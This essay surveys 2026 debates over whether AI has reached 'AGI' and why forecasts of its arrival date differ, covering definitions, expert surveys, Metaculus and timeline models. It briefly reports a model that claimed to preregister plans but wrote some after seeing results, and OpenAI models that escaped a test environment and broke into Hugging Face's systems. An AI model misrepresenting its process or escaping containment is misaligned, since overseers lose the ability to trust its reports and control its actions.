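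They answer the usual objections by pointing to people, real or imagined, whom everyone would call intelligent. Models invent facts, but people also misremember things. Models have no body, but the physicist Stephen Hawking interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. Models act only when prompted, but an oracle that spoke only when asked, and always answered correctly, would still be intelligent. Models need far more examples than a child does, but a chess master who took ten years to reach a given strength plays as well as one who reached it in a year.

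The chess comparison works if the definition covers only present performance, but not for anyone who counts speed of learning as part of intelligence. Learning speed would also matter to an employer whose software changes every year, because a worker who needs ten years to master each version would never finish before the next one arrived.

#### Replies to Chen and colleagues

The philosopher Tim Maudlin, commenting on Daily Nous, objects that behavior cannot define intelligence. An enormous look-up table that listed a good response to every possible input would behave perfectly without being intelligent. When we infer intelligence from another person's behavior, we also rely on knowing that a human brain produced it. He compares this to judging fruit in a grocery store, where a glance is normally enough, but not if you know that people have been making convincing imitations.

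A look-up table that did every task as well as people would be at capability parity, whatever we thought of its mind, so the example does not affect the human-level threshold. Maudlin's grocery store is more relevant. Nobody has tested AI on "almost all cognitive tasks", so Chen and colleagues have to infer the rest from the tasks researchers did test. That inference is fairly safe for people, whose abilities tend to go together, but much less safe for AI, whose abilities are uneven. This is a reason to doubt AI's performance, not just its inner workings, and a fair standard for machines has to allow for it.

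In *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, Vannacci (2026) argues that people are black boxes but language models are not, because engineers built the models to predict text and know the principle on which they work. On this view, that principle explains the models' behavior without any need to suppose intelligence. Leon Bergen, one of the four, counters that researchers still lack a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged. The letter's reasoning also implies, oddly, that people would no longer count as intelligent if neuroscientists fully explained how the brain produces behavior.

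Daniel Story makes a stronger objection in a shorter comment on Daily Nous. Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but they dismiss the requirement of a body as biased towards humans. Story notes that an alien who communicated only by radio might be very intelligent and still lack some human cognitive abilities, such as control of movement. The alien would not have general intelligence by the definition at the start of Chen and colleagues' commentary.

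*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post by the philosopher P. D. Magnus, similarly objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "AGI" as if they were the same. Chen, the lead author, states a narrower conclusion than the one in the commentary's title, that current models have general intelligence insofar as individual humans do. An individual human cannot read an X-ray, draft a contract and repair a compiler. An AI as general as one person may therefore be worse than professionals at most professional work, and the commentary gives little reason to think otherwise.

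### General since the first chatbots

Others who say that AGI is here rely on the word "general" alone. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, the Google executive who made that claim with Peter Norvig in 2023, explained his reasons to George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. He treats breadth and level of intelligence as separate dimensions, so a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended set of things. In his view, predicting the next word requires so much knowledge of the world that a system that masters language gains much broader abilities.

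Musser points out that human minds separate language from reasoning, since people who lose their language through brain damage can still do mathematics or compose music. Agüera y Arcas replies that language models have no such clean separation. If Agüera y Arcas is right, AI became general several years ago. But an AI can be general and still worse than people at most tasks, in which case it has not reached the human-level threshold.

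Two other veterans of the field who spoke to Musser were not satisfied. Joscha Bach thinks a truly intelligent system would learn from far less text than a person reads, instead of needing the whole internet. Ben Goertzel found that Astra did nothing he could not do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. Matching everything Goertzel can do would be a high standard for a machine, so his complaint seems to be more about originality than competence.

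### Almost: Claude Fable 5.2

In November 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, judged in his newsletter One Useful Thing that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was "almost" AGI. He defined AGI as AI "as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks" that people do on a computer. This definition leaves out physical work, dealing with other people and, as he admits, most actual jobs.

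Mollick gave the model several large projects and very little help. From a single request, it worked out how to control a small keyboard with a few light-up keys, though he knew of no public instructions for doing so, and wrote six games for it. It also rebuilt a demanding literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with a page for each of 35 major works, and Mollick found no major errors.

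Other results were less convincing. Mollick asked the model for a business that would earn $20,000 a year for twenty minutes of his time a month. It read public agendas from 201 local governments and designed a newsletter for equipment salespeople. He would have been impressed by the plan from a team of MBA students, but he stopped before launch because he doubted that the model could run the business. When he asked for original research, the model found that new company registrations rose about 17 percent when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. He thought the paper was better than what second-year doctoral students produce, but unpublishable as it stood. It was 182 pages long because the model had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. He had also asked the model to register its plans in advance, but it had not really done so, and it wrote some of them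 after seeing earlier results.

According to Mollick, the remaining weaknesses are harder to describe than simple errors. The first version of the Auden course was accurate and joyless, and the second was a children's game. The model fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but it found none of them itself. He could not always tell whether it lacked taste or he had failed to explain what he wanted.

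His definition is much easier to apply than Brockman's or Huang's because it specifies a comparison group and a set of tasks. The evidence is limited, though, because one person chose and judged the projects, and no human expert attempted them for comparison. Some standards were also too high for people. Few human experts could run a profitable business on twenty minutes of the owner's attention a month, and Mollick says he would question anyone who promised to. The research paper more clearly fell short, since second-year students are not yet experts.

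Mollick called OpenAI's o3 a "jagged AGI" in the spring of 2025, and he uses the phrase again for Fable 5.2. The two models differ so much in ability that a label covering both gives a reader little idea of what either can do. His list of projects is therefore more useful than the label.

### Not yet

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thought in early 2026 that AGI "could arrive in 5 years", according to Todd. He defines AGI as "a system that can exhibit all the cognitive capabilities humans can", one of the definitions that the AI policy researcher Helen Toner has collected. This extreme standard makes it easy to defend his view that AGI has not yet arrived, because one missing capability is enough to disqualify a system. Brockman's AGI, which is jagged by his own account, might therefore never qualify.

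Walsh applied a similar standard to Astra. He told Information Age that he would eat his hat if researchers could not find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. In Scienceline's *From AI to AGI* (2026), the philosopher Raphaël Millière describes the kind of failure Walsh may have in mind. An image generator could draw a pelican riding a bicycle, but when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican, it drew the pelican on top again. A seven-year-old girl drew the reversed scene correctly at once. The example predates Astra and involves a different sort of model, so it does not prove Walsh right, but it shows that his prediction is easy to test.

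In spring 2026, Todd argued against calling the AI of the time AGI. He noted that models could be cheated when they managed a vending machine, struggled with simple websites and could not finish a Pokémon game that children complete. Astra's scores on computer use have weakened the point about websites. Todd also rejected the reply that models already have the raw intelligence and lack only the right software around them, arguing that if nobody has built that software, nobody has built AGI.

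Todd also gives a reason to keep the standard high. An AI with narrower abilities than people is a tool that makes workers more productive, while one that can do almost everything people can do would be more like an addition to the workforce. If everyone calls today's systems AGI and the world stays much the same, those who expect great changes from AGI will seem to have been wrong. This argument is about the effects of using the word, so a person could accept it and still agree with Brockman about everything Astra can do.

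After Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on nearly every level of the ARC Prize Foundation's game-based test, the foundation wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The foundation defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill that a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that fails the test falls short of AGI by this definition, but passing doesn't establish how well it learns everything else.

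The foundation had warned when it launched the test, months earlier, that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this was not a new standard. It also admitted that it had wrongly expected a gap in efficiency between people and machines to remain even after machines could finish the games. By late November, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all scored above 97 percent, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, so the games no longer distinguish the best systems from people or from one another.

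Astra showed no leap on other tests. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index, the same score as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If Astra marks a boundary, it does so only on some abilities.

### Tests that people have proposed

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, compared the model's results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. Its *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a standard of evidence, and states that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI".

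The society's table lists each test, what it evaluates and the evidence for Astra. The only evidence it lists for the Turing test, which is the oldest, and the Lovelace Test comes from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace Test by producing something that its designers cannot explain from the way they built it. The society's survey also includes Nilsson's employment test, which requires a machine to do jobs that people ordinarily do, along with the coffee test and measures of robots and self-driving cars. Astra has strong results in mathematics, software and unfamiliar games, but nobody has evaluated it directly on several of the other abilities that researchers have proposed as parts of general intelligence.

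The society distinguishes between the systems involved. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid flow always have smooth solutions. An internal model stronger than Astra found the proof, and Astra helped to formalize and check it. Crediting "AI" with the proof therefore means crediting at least two systems, and a definition that requires one system to do everything could not count the proof in Astra's favor.

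#### The Marcus and Brundage test

The society's comparison includes a test by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, which Marcus cited in his reply to Huang. It began as a bet on whether AI could do eight of ten quite different tasks by the end of 2027. Marcus, a prominent sceptic, doubted that it would, but both agreed that success at eight would be strong evidence for the "general" in AGI. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning a new video game quickly and writing legal briefs without invented cases. Three others require Pulitzer-calibre books, Oscar-calibre screenplays and Nobel-calibre discoveries.

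Passing requires success on eight of the ten tasks, and three of them call for work at the level of a major prize. A system that did the other seven perfectly would still need one prize-level success. Hardly any person would pass, so failing does not show that an AI is below the level of a typical adult or even a typical professional. A pass would be impressive and would probably satisfy most people who now say AI has not reached human level.

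The test's main merit is that a sceptic and an optimist agreed on it before they knew the result, so neither can easily change the standard afterwards. Most claims made in September 2026 lack this safeguard. The two still need judges to decide whether a book is "Pulitzer-calibre", but that is easier to judge than whether a machine is intelligent.

### A fuzzy cloud

Toner thinks the dispute over whether AGI has arrived is a sign that the term is no longer useful. She compares AGI to a fuzzy cloud of related ideas. Some people use it to mean a system that matches humans and others a system that exceeds them, and people also disagree about whether to include all tasks or only cognitive ones.

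The differences between definitions of AGI did not matter when the term became current in the early 2000s. Every existing program was narrow, doing one job such as filtering spam or reading postcodes, and "AGI" pointed in a clear enough direction. The differences matter now because AI's abilities are uneven, so a system may satisfy one definition years before another. If AI improved smoothly, from the level of a preschool child to that of a PhD graduate, a system would satisfy all the definitions at about the same time. Toner argues that the best systems now meet some people's definitions and fall well short of others'. Serious people have declared the arrival of AGI at various times since April 2025, while others still put it a decade or more away.

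She thinks vague words such as "love" and "justice" can be useful, but she objects to "AGI" because speakers and listeners can understand it so differently. A speaker may now mean a chatbot with a search tool, while one listener imagines an AI that could run civilisation and another imagines a copy of the human brain. She would rather people named the specific change they expect, such as the full automation of AI research.

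The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has replied to arguments of this kind by pointing out that growing disagreement near a vague destination does not show that the destination is meaningless. Travellers driving to the mountains agree on the route for hours and begin to argue about whether they have arrived only when they reach the foothills. Their argument is no reason to doubt that the mountains exist, and it even suggests that the mountains are close.

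Irving's point refutes the claim, which some critics draw from the present confusion, that AGI was always an empty idea. It is a much weaker objection to Toner, who agrees that the term was useful when AGI was far off and says only that it is misleading now that AGI is closer. The travellers still need the name of a village if they want to meet in the mountains, and a government or company that must act when AI reaches human level needs an equally specific definition of that level.

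The dispute is also weaker evidence of arrival than the comparison suggests. Companies now have money at stake in the term, so claims and denials would grow louder however far AI was from the goal. Better evidence that AI has entered the range of proposed thresholds is that it meets some serious definitions of human level, which is true regardless of the dispute.

### Whether AGI is a milestone

Unlike Toner, who objects to the word, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the idea that anything important happens at the threshold. They wrote *AGI is not a milestone* (2025) after OpenAI released o3 and several commentators declared it AGI. They contrast AGI with the atomic bomb, whose first explosion was unmistakable and affected the world immediately. They expect AGI's arrival to be neither as clear nor as immediate in its effects.

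Narayanan and Kapoor first argue that a capable AI changes the economy little until firms build products around it, train staff and reorganise their work, which took decades with electricity and computers. People also move to tasks that machines have not yet taken over, so there may never be a moment when everyone becomes redundant. They also distinguish capability, how well a system solves the problems people give it, from power, what people allow it to do. A very capable system has little power if its owners limit what it can access, and Narayanan and Kapoor believe that business incentives and regulation can keep its power limited.

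Narayanan and Kapoor find a flaw in each way of defining AGI. OpenAI's definition requires a system to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, which depends partly on conditions outside the system. However capable an AI is, it cannot do a medical researcher's job if society forbids it to run experiments on people. Definitions based on a system's inner workings are hard to apply because researchers cannot easily observe them. Definitions based on test scores encourage companies to train for the tests. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that people can identify AGI only after its effects are known.

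Much of this has held up. In 2025 they described a hypothetical successor to o3 that would meet some definitions of AGI and still fail at many real tasks, which fairly describes Astra. Brockman spoke of looking back in a few years to see when AGI was created. Axios reports that OpenAI delayed the launch for more safety tests because the model might have reached a "critical" level of hacking ability under the company's own rules. A narrow capability threshold therefore changed what OpenAI did, while the arrival of AGI, which its president personally believed had happened, required no further action.

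The distinction between capability and power has held up less well. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had decided to give them that power. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that a better-built test environment would have contained the models. But more capable systems need better environments to contain them, so capability and power are not as independent as the argument requires.

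They make one exception for AI that can improve itself without limit, which could have sudden effects, and they favor early warning of that ability. They add that definitions of AGI do not capture it, since AI might reach human level without it or acquire it first.

### Disagreements about words and about facts

One way to sort these disputes is to ask what the two sides would still disagree about if they used the same definition. Mollick's definition works for this because it specifies a group of people and a set of tasks.

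| Dispute | Effect of a shared definition | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas and Bach, over whether language models are general | Mostly ends it | Little, since both accept that the models learned from vast amounts of text |
| Chen and colleagues and Maudlin, over whether behavior shows intelligence | Ends it as far as the threshold is concerned | A philosophical question about minds |
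| Brockman and Mollick, over whether the best models are there yet | Narrows it | Whether the models' weakest work is as good as an expert's |
| Brockman and Hassabis, over how complete AGI has to be | Mostly ends it | Whether written notes can replace lasting memory |
| Todd and Narayanan and Kapoor, over what human-level AI would change | No effect | How fast the economy would respond |

The first two disputes are the most prominent in the philosophical literature, but they matter least to people making decisions. An employer or a minister who knew exactly what an AI could do would learn nothing more of practical use from hearing that it was "really" general or "really" intelligent.

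Brockman and Mollick disagree slightly. Both consider intellectual work on a computer, and both accept that AI is jagged. In September, Brockman thought that AI had reached human level. In November, Mollick, judging a newer model, thought that it almost had. Part of the disagreement is over definitions, because AI could do every task to some minimum standard without doing it as well as an expert. A blind comparison like GDPval's could settle the rest if it used a broad sample of office projects that start without a finished brief. The judges would also have to record whether the AI noticed its own bad work, which is where Mollick found it weakest.

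None of those who claimed in 2026 that AI had reached human level used a definition that specifies both a skilled comparison group and the share of tasks on which AI must match it. Under definitions that specify both, the evidence suggests that AI has not reached human level yet, though the gap is shrinking. Under definitions without a skilled comparison group, the claims are defensible, and some could have been made in 2023.

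Todd's dispute with Narayanan and Kapoor is different because no test of an AI system could settle it. Even if both sides agreed that a model could do everything an expert does at a keyboard, Todd would expect unprecedented growth or people losing control, while Narayanan and Kapoor would expect decades of gradual adoption. They disagree about how firms, workers and governments would respond to such a system, and the answer would appear in employment and output figures some years later.

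## Why forecasts of the date disagree

People who think that AI has not yet reached human level disagree about when it will. Forecasts published in 2026 range from 2027 to 2098. Much of that spread arises because forecasters use similar names for different events, but they would still disagree if they all dated the same one.

### The expert panel's 2050

In April and May 2026, the panelists of LEAP estimated when AGI would arrive, using a definition that covers nearly all office work. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave an 80 percent chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. The panel's superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, gave the same 80 percent chance and a median date of 2047.

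The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives this century, which they give an 80 percent chance. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore half of 80 percent, or 40 percent, and the chance by 2065 is three quarters of 80 percent, or 60 percent. The chance reaches 50 percent at about 2057. This is approximate because it treats the median answers to two questions as if one person had given them.

The experts were also forecasting a vote, because the question was when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks her colleagues will take three years to accept it should answer 2043. One who was using the stricter definition in the institute's footnote would answer later still.

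An earlier LEAP question caused more trouble. It described several scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked what share of the panel would choose each as the best match, but the institute reported the answers as probabilities. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a critic's post, objected that the question had not asked for probabilities. Suppose a panelist gives rapid progress a 30 percent chance and expects everyone to recognise it if it happens. She could answer 30 percent, the average over all the futures she considers possible, or zero, because in the likeliest future nobody chooses that scenario. According to a comment under *Introducing LEAP* (2025), the institute accepted the point and changed its report. The AGI question avoids this problem because it asks for a probability, though only the probability that the panel will agree.

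### Two AI Impacts questions, 56 years apart

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers about HLMI since 2016. The median date for HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, and 2047 in 2023, when 2,778 researchers took part. The 2023 date for the full automation of labor was 2116. In a newer survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median for HLMI moved to 2042 and the date for the full automation of labor to 2098, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio.

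AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 replies. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. The answers were 21 months old when published, so they predate every model in the previous two sections except the first GPT-4 versions and their contemporaries.

A gap of 56 years is hard to defend, since machines that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Different researchers answered the two questions, so no one contradicted themselves, but the two groups cannot both be right. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey still do not know why the gap is so large.

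The word "occupation" may make people think of physical work, but the order of the questions could also explain the gap. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents were asked about the full automation of labor only after they had estimated dates for particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought of the job hardest to automate will probably give a late date for all jobs. The HLMI group had no such prompt. If this explanation is right, the full-automation group gave the later date, 2098 rather than 2042, because its members had just thought of a hard case.

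### Metaculus and its old criteria

Metaculus is a website that combines volunteers' forecasts of events. In mid-2026 its users expected the first "weakly general" AI on 3 September 2027, with the middle half of the forecast between September 2026 and November 2029. They expected the first "general" AI on 8 November 2030, with a range from March 2028 to October 2036.

Both dates depend on resolution criteria, the conditions for counting a question as answered. The weaker question requires a single system to pass a text-only Turing test, solve 90 percent of a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, and reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics part of the SAT, an American university entrance exam. The system must also explore all 24 rooms of the 1980s video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. The general question, copied on Longterm Wiki, requires a system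 to pass a two-hour Turing test with expert questioners, score well on a broad knowledge test and a programming test, and control a robot that assembles a detailed model Ferrari from the instructions.

Old criteria can keep a question open after AI has acquired the abilities the question was meant to test. The SAT condition requires that a system has seen fewer than ten SAT exams in training. That was a sensible guard against memorisation when Metaculus users wrote it, but today's language models learn from so much of the internet that hardly any could meet it. The Turing test follows the format of the Loebner Prize, a contest last held in 2019. No AI company has much reason to run a leading model through a forty-year-old video game under the stated limits. A user who forecasts the date therefore has to guess whether anyone will run the tests and how strictly Metaculus will interpret the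 rules.

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* reported a date about 25 years earlier than the one Metaculus users had given in early 2020. The date for the weaker question has since slipped to 2027, although AI has become far better at mathematics, language and games. Some users may have been too optimistic, but a later date despite this progress is what one would expect if the question had become hard to resolve.

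### The AI Futures Project and other named forecasters

The AI Futures Project is a small research group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI automates coding in 2027 and soon takes over its own development. The group defines two of its milestones by what an AI company would choose. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) define an Automated Coder as existing once a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher exists, roughly, once a company would rather rely on AI alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

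The group's dates have moved in both directions. At the end of 2025 its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his prediction to "around 2030", according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’, expert warns*, and the group's model put superintelligence in 2034. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance of Top-Expert-Dominating AI before 2028.

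The biggest reason for the November change was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration came from AI itself. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. They published quickly, warned of possible errors, and have not settled on why their model's estimate was so low. Lifland's median date for the Superhuman AI Researcher moved from about 2030 to 2027.

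The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts the direction of the change but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent. He thinks people were belatedly accepting what the companies had been reporting for months. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, went further at a conference in October, saying superintelligence was a year to eighteen months away, according to NDTV's *Superintelligent AI Could Be A Year Away*. Turner cares most about whether a system can combine persuasion, strategy and hacking well enough to act on its own, and he expects its abilities to remain uneven. His "superintelligence" could therefore arrive before AI that matches people at everything.

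Forecasters also tend to move their dates in the same direction at around the same time. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked about fifteen forecasters who used roughly the same definition, that AI can do most purely cognitive labor better, faster and more cheaply than people. Most moved their dates earlier between 2023 and early 2025. Several then moved them later during 2025, and everyone who revised between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. They were reacting to the same model releases, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent forecasters would be.

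### How much of the spread comes from definitions

| Forecast | What has to happen | When made | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | An AI company would choose AI researchers over the best people working without AI | November 2026 | 2027 |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" | One system passes four tests | Mid-2026 | September 2027 |
| Metaculus, "general" | One system passes four harder tests, one of them with a robot | Mid-2026 | November 2030 |
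| AI Impacts, HLMI | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than workers | December 2024 | 2042 |
| LEAP experts | A majority of the panel agrees that one system beats the 90th-percentile professional at 90 percent of the tasks in every office job | April and May 2026 | 2050, if this century |
| AI Impacts, all occupations | Machines could be built to do any job better and more cheaply | December 2024 | 2098 |

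A less demanding standard can make the forecast date even earlier. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), experienced workers made more than 60,000 evaluations of AI's performance on text-based work tasks. The paper projects that by 2030 AI will complete most such tasks to a "minimally sufficient" quality 88 to 97 percent of the time. An AI could do that and still be worse than most professionals, so the projection is compatible with LEAP's forecast of 2050.

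The effect of mixing definitions can be calculated. Suppose a journalist collects forecasts of "human-level AI" made under three definitions, in equal numbers. The mean dates are 2027, 2032 and 2050, and under each definition the forecasts have a standard deviation of five years, which is a variance of 25. The overall mean is 2036.3, and the variance of the whole collection is the average variance within the definitions plus the variance between their means:

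25 + [(2027 − 2036.3)² + (2032 − 2036.3)² + (2050 − 2036.3)²] / 3 ≈ 25 + 97.6 ≈ 123

Differences in definition account for about 80 percent of the variance in the forecasts (97.6 of 123 squared years). A journalist who ignored the definitions would report that experts differ wildly, with a standard deviation of 11 years, even though those who share a definition are within about five years of one another. She might also report an average date of 2036, which hardly any of the experts chose.

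The 80 percent share depends on the assumed standard deviation of five years, and real forecasts are less certain than that. The middle half of LEAP's forecast runs from 2039 to 2065, which implies a standard deviation of about 19 years if the distribution is normal. Using 19 years for the third definition and five for the others raises the total variance to about 238 and lowers the share due to definitions to about 41 percent.

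Definitions are only part of the problem, because forecasters also disagree when they answer identical questions. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that across all of the panel's questions, about half of the variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. Sarma and colleagues likewise report that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

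The table also shows disagreement that differences in definition don't explain. HLMI is stricter than LEAP's AGI, since it covers physical work and makes no exception for the hardest tenth of tasks, yet its date is eight years earlier. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as demanding as LEAP's AGI, yet Lifland and colleagues give it a 35 to 65 percent chance before 2028. LEAP's median expert gave AGI only a 25 percent chance by 2039, even assuming it arrives this century. That may be partly because LEAP's experts answered before METR's estimate.

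### Questions with several conditions

A question that requires several conditions to be met will usually have a later forecast date than a question about any one of them. Suppose that AI has a 50 percent chance of meeting each of four conditions by 2030. If the conditions are independent, the chance that it meets all four is 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. If AI must meet either all of them or none, the chance is 50 percent. With a moderate correlation (0.5 between every pair, in a multivariate normal model), it is 20 percent.

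A question that requires several conditions to be met can have a later median date than any of those conditions alone. If a forecaster's date for each of four independent conditions follows a normal curve centred on 2030 with a standard deviation of five years, each condition has about an 84 percent chance of being met by 2035. The chance that all four are met by then is about 50 percent (0.84⁴ ≈ 0.5), so the median for the whole question is 2035, five years later than the median for each condition.

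The conditions in the Metaculus general question are probably somewhere between independent and perfectly correlated. A better language model usually improves at conversation, general knowledge and programming together, but building the model Ferrari also depends on robot hands, which improve separately. Someone must also run the tests. If there is only an 80 percent chance that anyone will do so by 2030, the chance of meeting every condition by then falls from 50 percent to 40, even if the other conditions are perfectly correlated.

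Graders also have to apply all the conditions in a forecast. The annual *State of AI Report*, by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions for the next twelve months and marks them a year later, counting every condition. By that rule, two of its ten predictions from 2025 were right, five partly right and three wrong. The last of its nine new predictions is "AGI 2027". In *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), Jason Lee (2026) points out that this is the only one without a definition, so graders have no stated conditions to check.

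### Different models of progress

Forecasters who agree on the event and on the latest measurements can still extend the trend differently. The AI Futures Project's first model used the trend in METR's time horizon to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. In April 2026 Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the 80 percent horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years of work to one.

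A simple calculation that leaves out most of the group's model shows roughly how much each change matters. The longest 80 percent horizon on 20 April 2026 was 1.5 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, a one-year horizon is 10.4 doublings away and a three-year horizon is 12.0.

| Horizon needed | Doubling every 5.5 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doublings start at 4 months and each takes 10 percent less time than the last |
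|---|---|---|---|
| 3 working years | October 2031 | April 2030 | September 2028 |
| 1 working year | January 2031 | October 2029 | July 2028 |

The date depends most on the shape of the curve. If each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the date comes more than a year earlier than on a steady trend, and the choice between a one-year and a three-year threshold hardly matters. With a first doubling of 4 months, all the doublings would add up to 40 months (4 / 0.1), so the horizon would become infinite in August 2029. People who find that absurd will prefer a steady trend, but those who think an AI that can manage a one-year project can also manage a ten-year project may not find it absurd.

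*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) concedes that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, and that people strongly disagree about whether the trend should accelerate. The group therefore turned to other measures, such as how much AI speeds up the work of software engineers. In November its methods gave dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. The methods agree fairly well, but several of them depend on METR's estimate or on what Anthropic reports about itself, so an error in those sources would affect several methods at once.

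Mertens and colleagues distinguish a "crashing wave", in which AI suddenly becomes able to do a narrow set of tasks, from a "rising tide", in which it gets steadily better at a broad range. They found little sign of waves. AI's success rate on text tasks that take people about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60 percent in the spring of 2024 to over 70 percent in the summer of 2025. Forecasters who expect broad, steady progress can extrapolate from average scores, but those who expect a wave in AI research itself, as the AI Futures Project does, will think that averages over the whole economy are little help in predicting the date.

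### Bottlenecks

LEAP's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 percent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster expects it by 2028. Both groups nevertheless put AGI about twenty years later. They evidently think something else will hold AI back even after it can do such tasks.

This difference is hard to settle with test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 and people who expected it later had predicted the year's progress about equally well. The two groups disagree over what high scores imply. Epoch AI calls this a crucial difference between Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize who has argued that human-level AI is decades away. Both could correctly predict next year's scores without either having to revise his forecast of the date.

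The main argument for early dates is that once AI can do all the work of AI research, it would fix its own remaining weaknesses, including poor memory and clumsy planning. The argument against is that research has bottlenecks too. Companies still need people for "research taste", the judgment about which ideas are worth trying, and Lifland and colleagues get their dates partly by extrapolating how fast AI is acquiring it. If taste improves much more slowly than coding skill, AI could write nearly all of a laboratory's code for years without replacing its researchers. Under LEAP's definition, a single office profession that is hard to automate would also delay the date.

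A forecaster can think that AGI requires a breakthrough and still expect it soon. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that the publication Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers in October 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of the researchers, 22.3 percent thought that AGI already existed, 24.3 percent expected it within two years and 19.4 percent within three to five, a total of 66 percent. Yet 52.4 percent thought that it required a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18 percent of the sample must have belonged to both groups. The sample is small, but the combination is reasonable for anyone who expects breakthroughs to come quickly.

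### Framing effects

The form of a question can change the date people forecast for the same event. AI Impacts asked some respondents for the year by which HLMI would have a given probability, such as 50 percent, and others for its probability within a given number of years. Consistent beliefs would imply the same date either way, but respondents' answers tended to imply later dates when they had to supply the probability. According to Sarma and colleagues, such effects can move estimates by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

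Forecast dates also depend on analysts' choices. Each respondent to AI Impacts' surveys gives three points, each consisting of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how analysts turn these points into a headline date by fitting a smooth curve to each person's points and then combining the curves into one. A curve with two adjustable numbers generally cannot pass through three points exactly, so the analyst has to decide which errors to tolerate. The analyst also has to choose how to combine people's answers. If three experts have median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2100, the middle date is 2040 but the average is about 2057.

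Readers also confuse the most likely year with the median. *AI 2027* described the year its authors thought most likely, and Kokotajlo has explained that their median was already later when they published it. AI could arrive many decades after the most likely year but only a few years before it, and those late possibilities make the median later without changing the most likely year. When the group moved its dates at the end of 2025, part of what looked like a failed prediction came from readers switching from one figure to the other.

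### Incentives and track records

Company leaders give some of the earliest dates, and they benefit when investors believe them. A reader commenting on Benjamin Todd's essay *The case for AGI by 2030* called them "outrageously motivated" to state short timelines and compared trusting them on AGI to trusting tobacco executives on the safety of tobacco.

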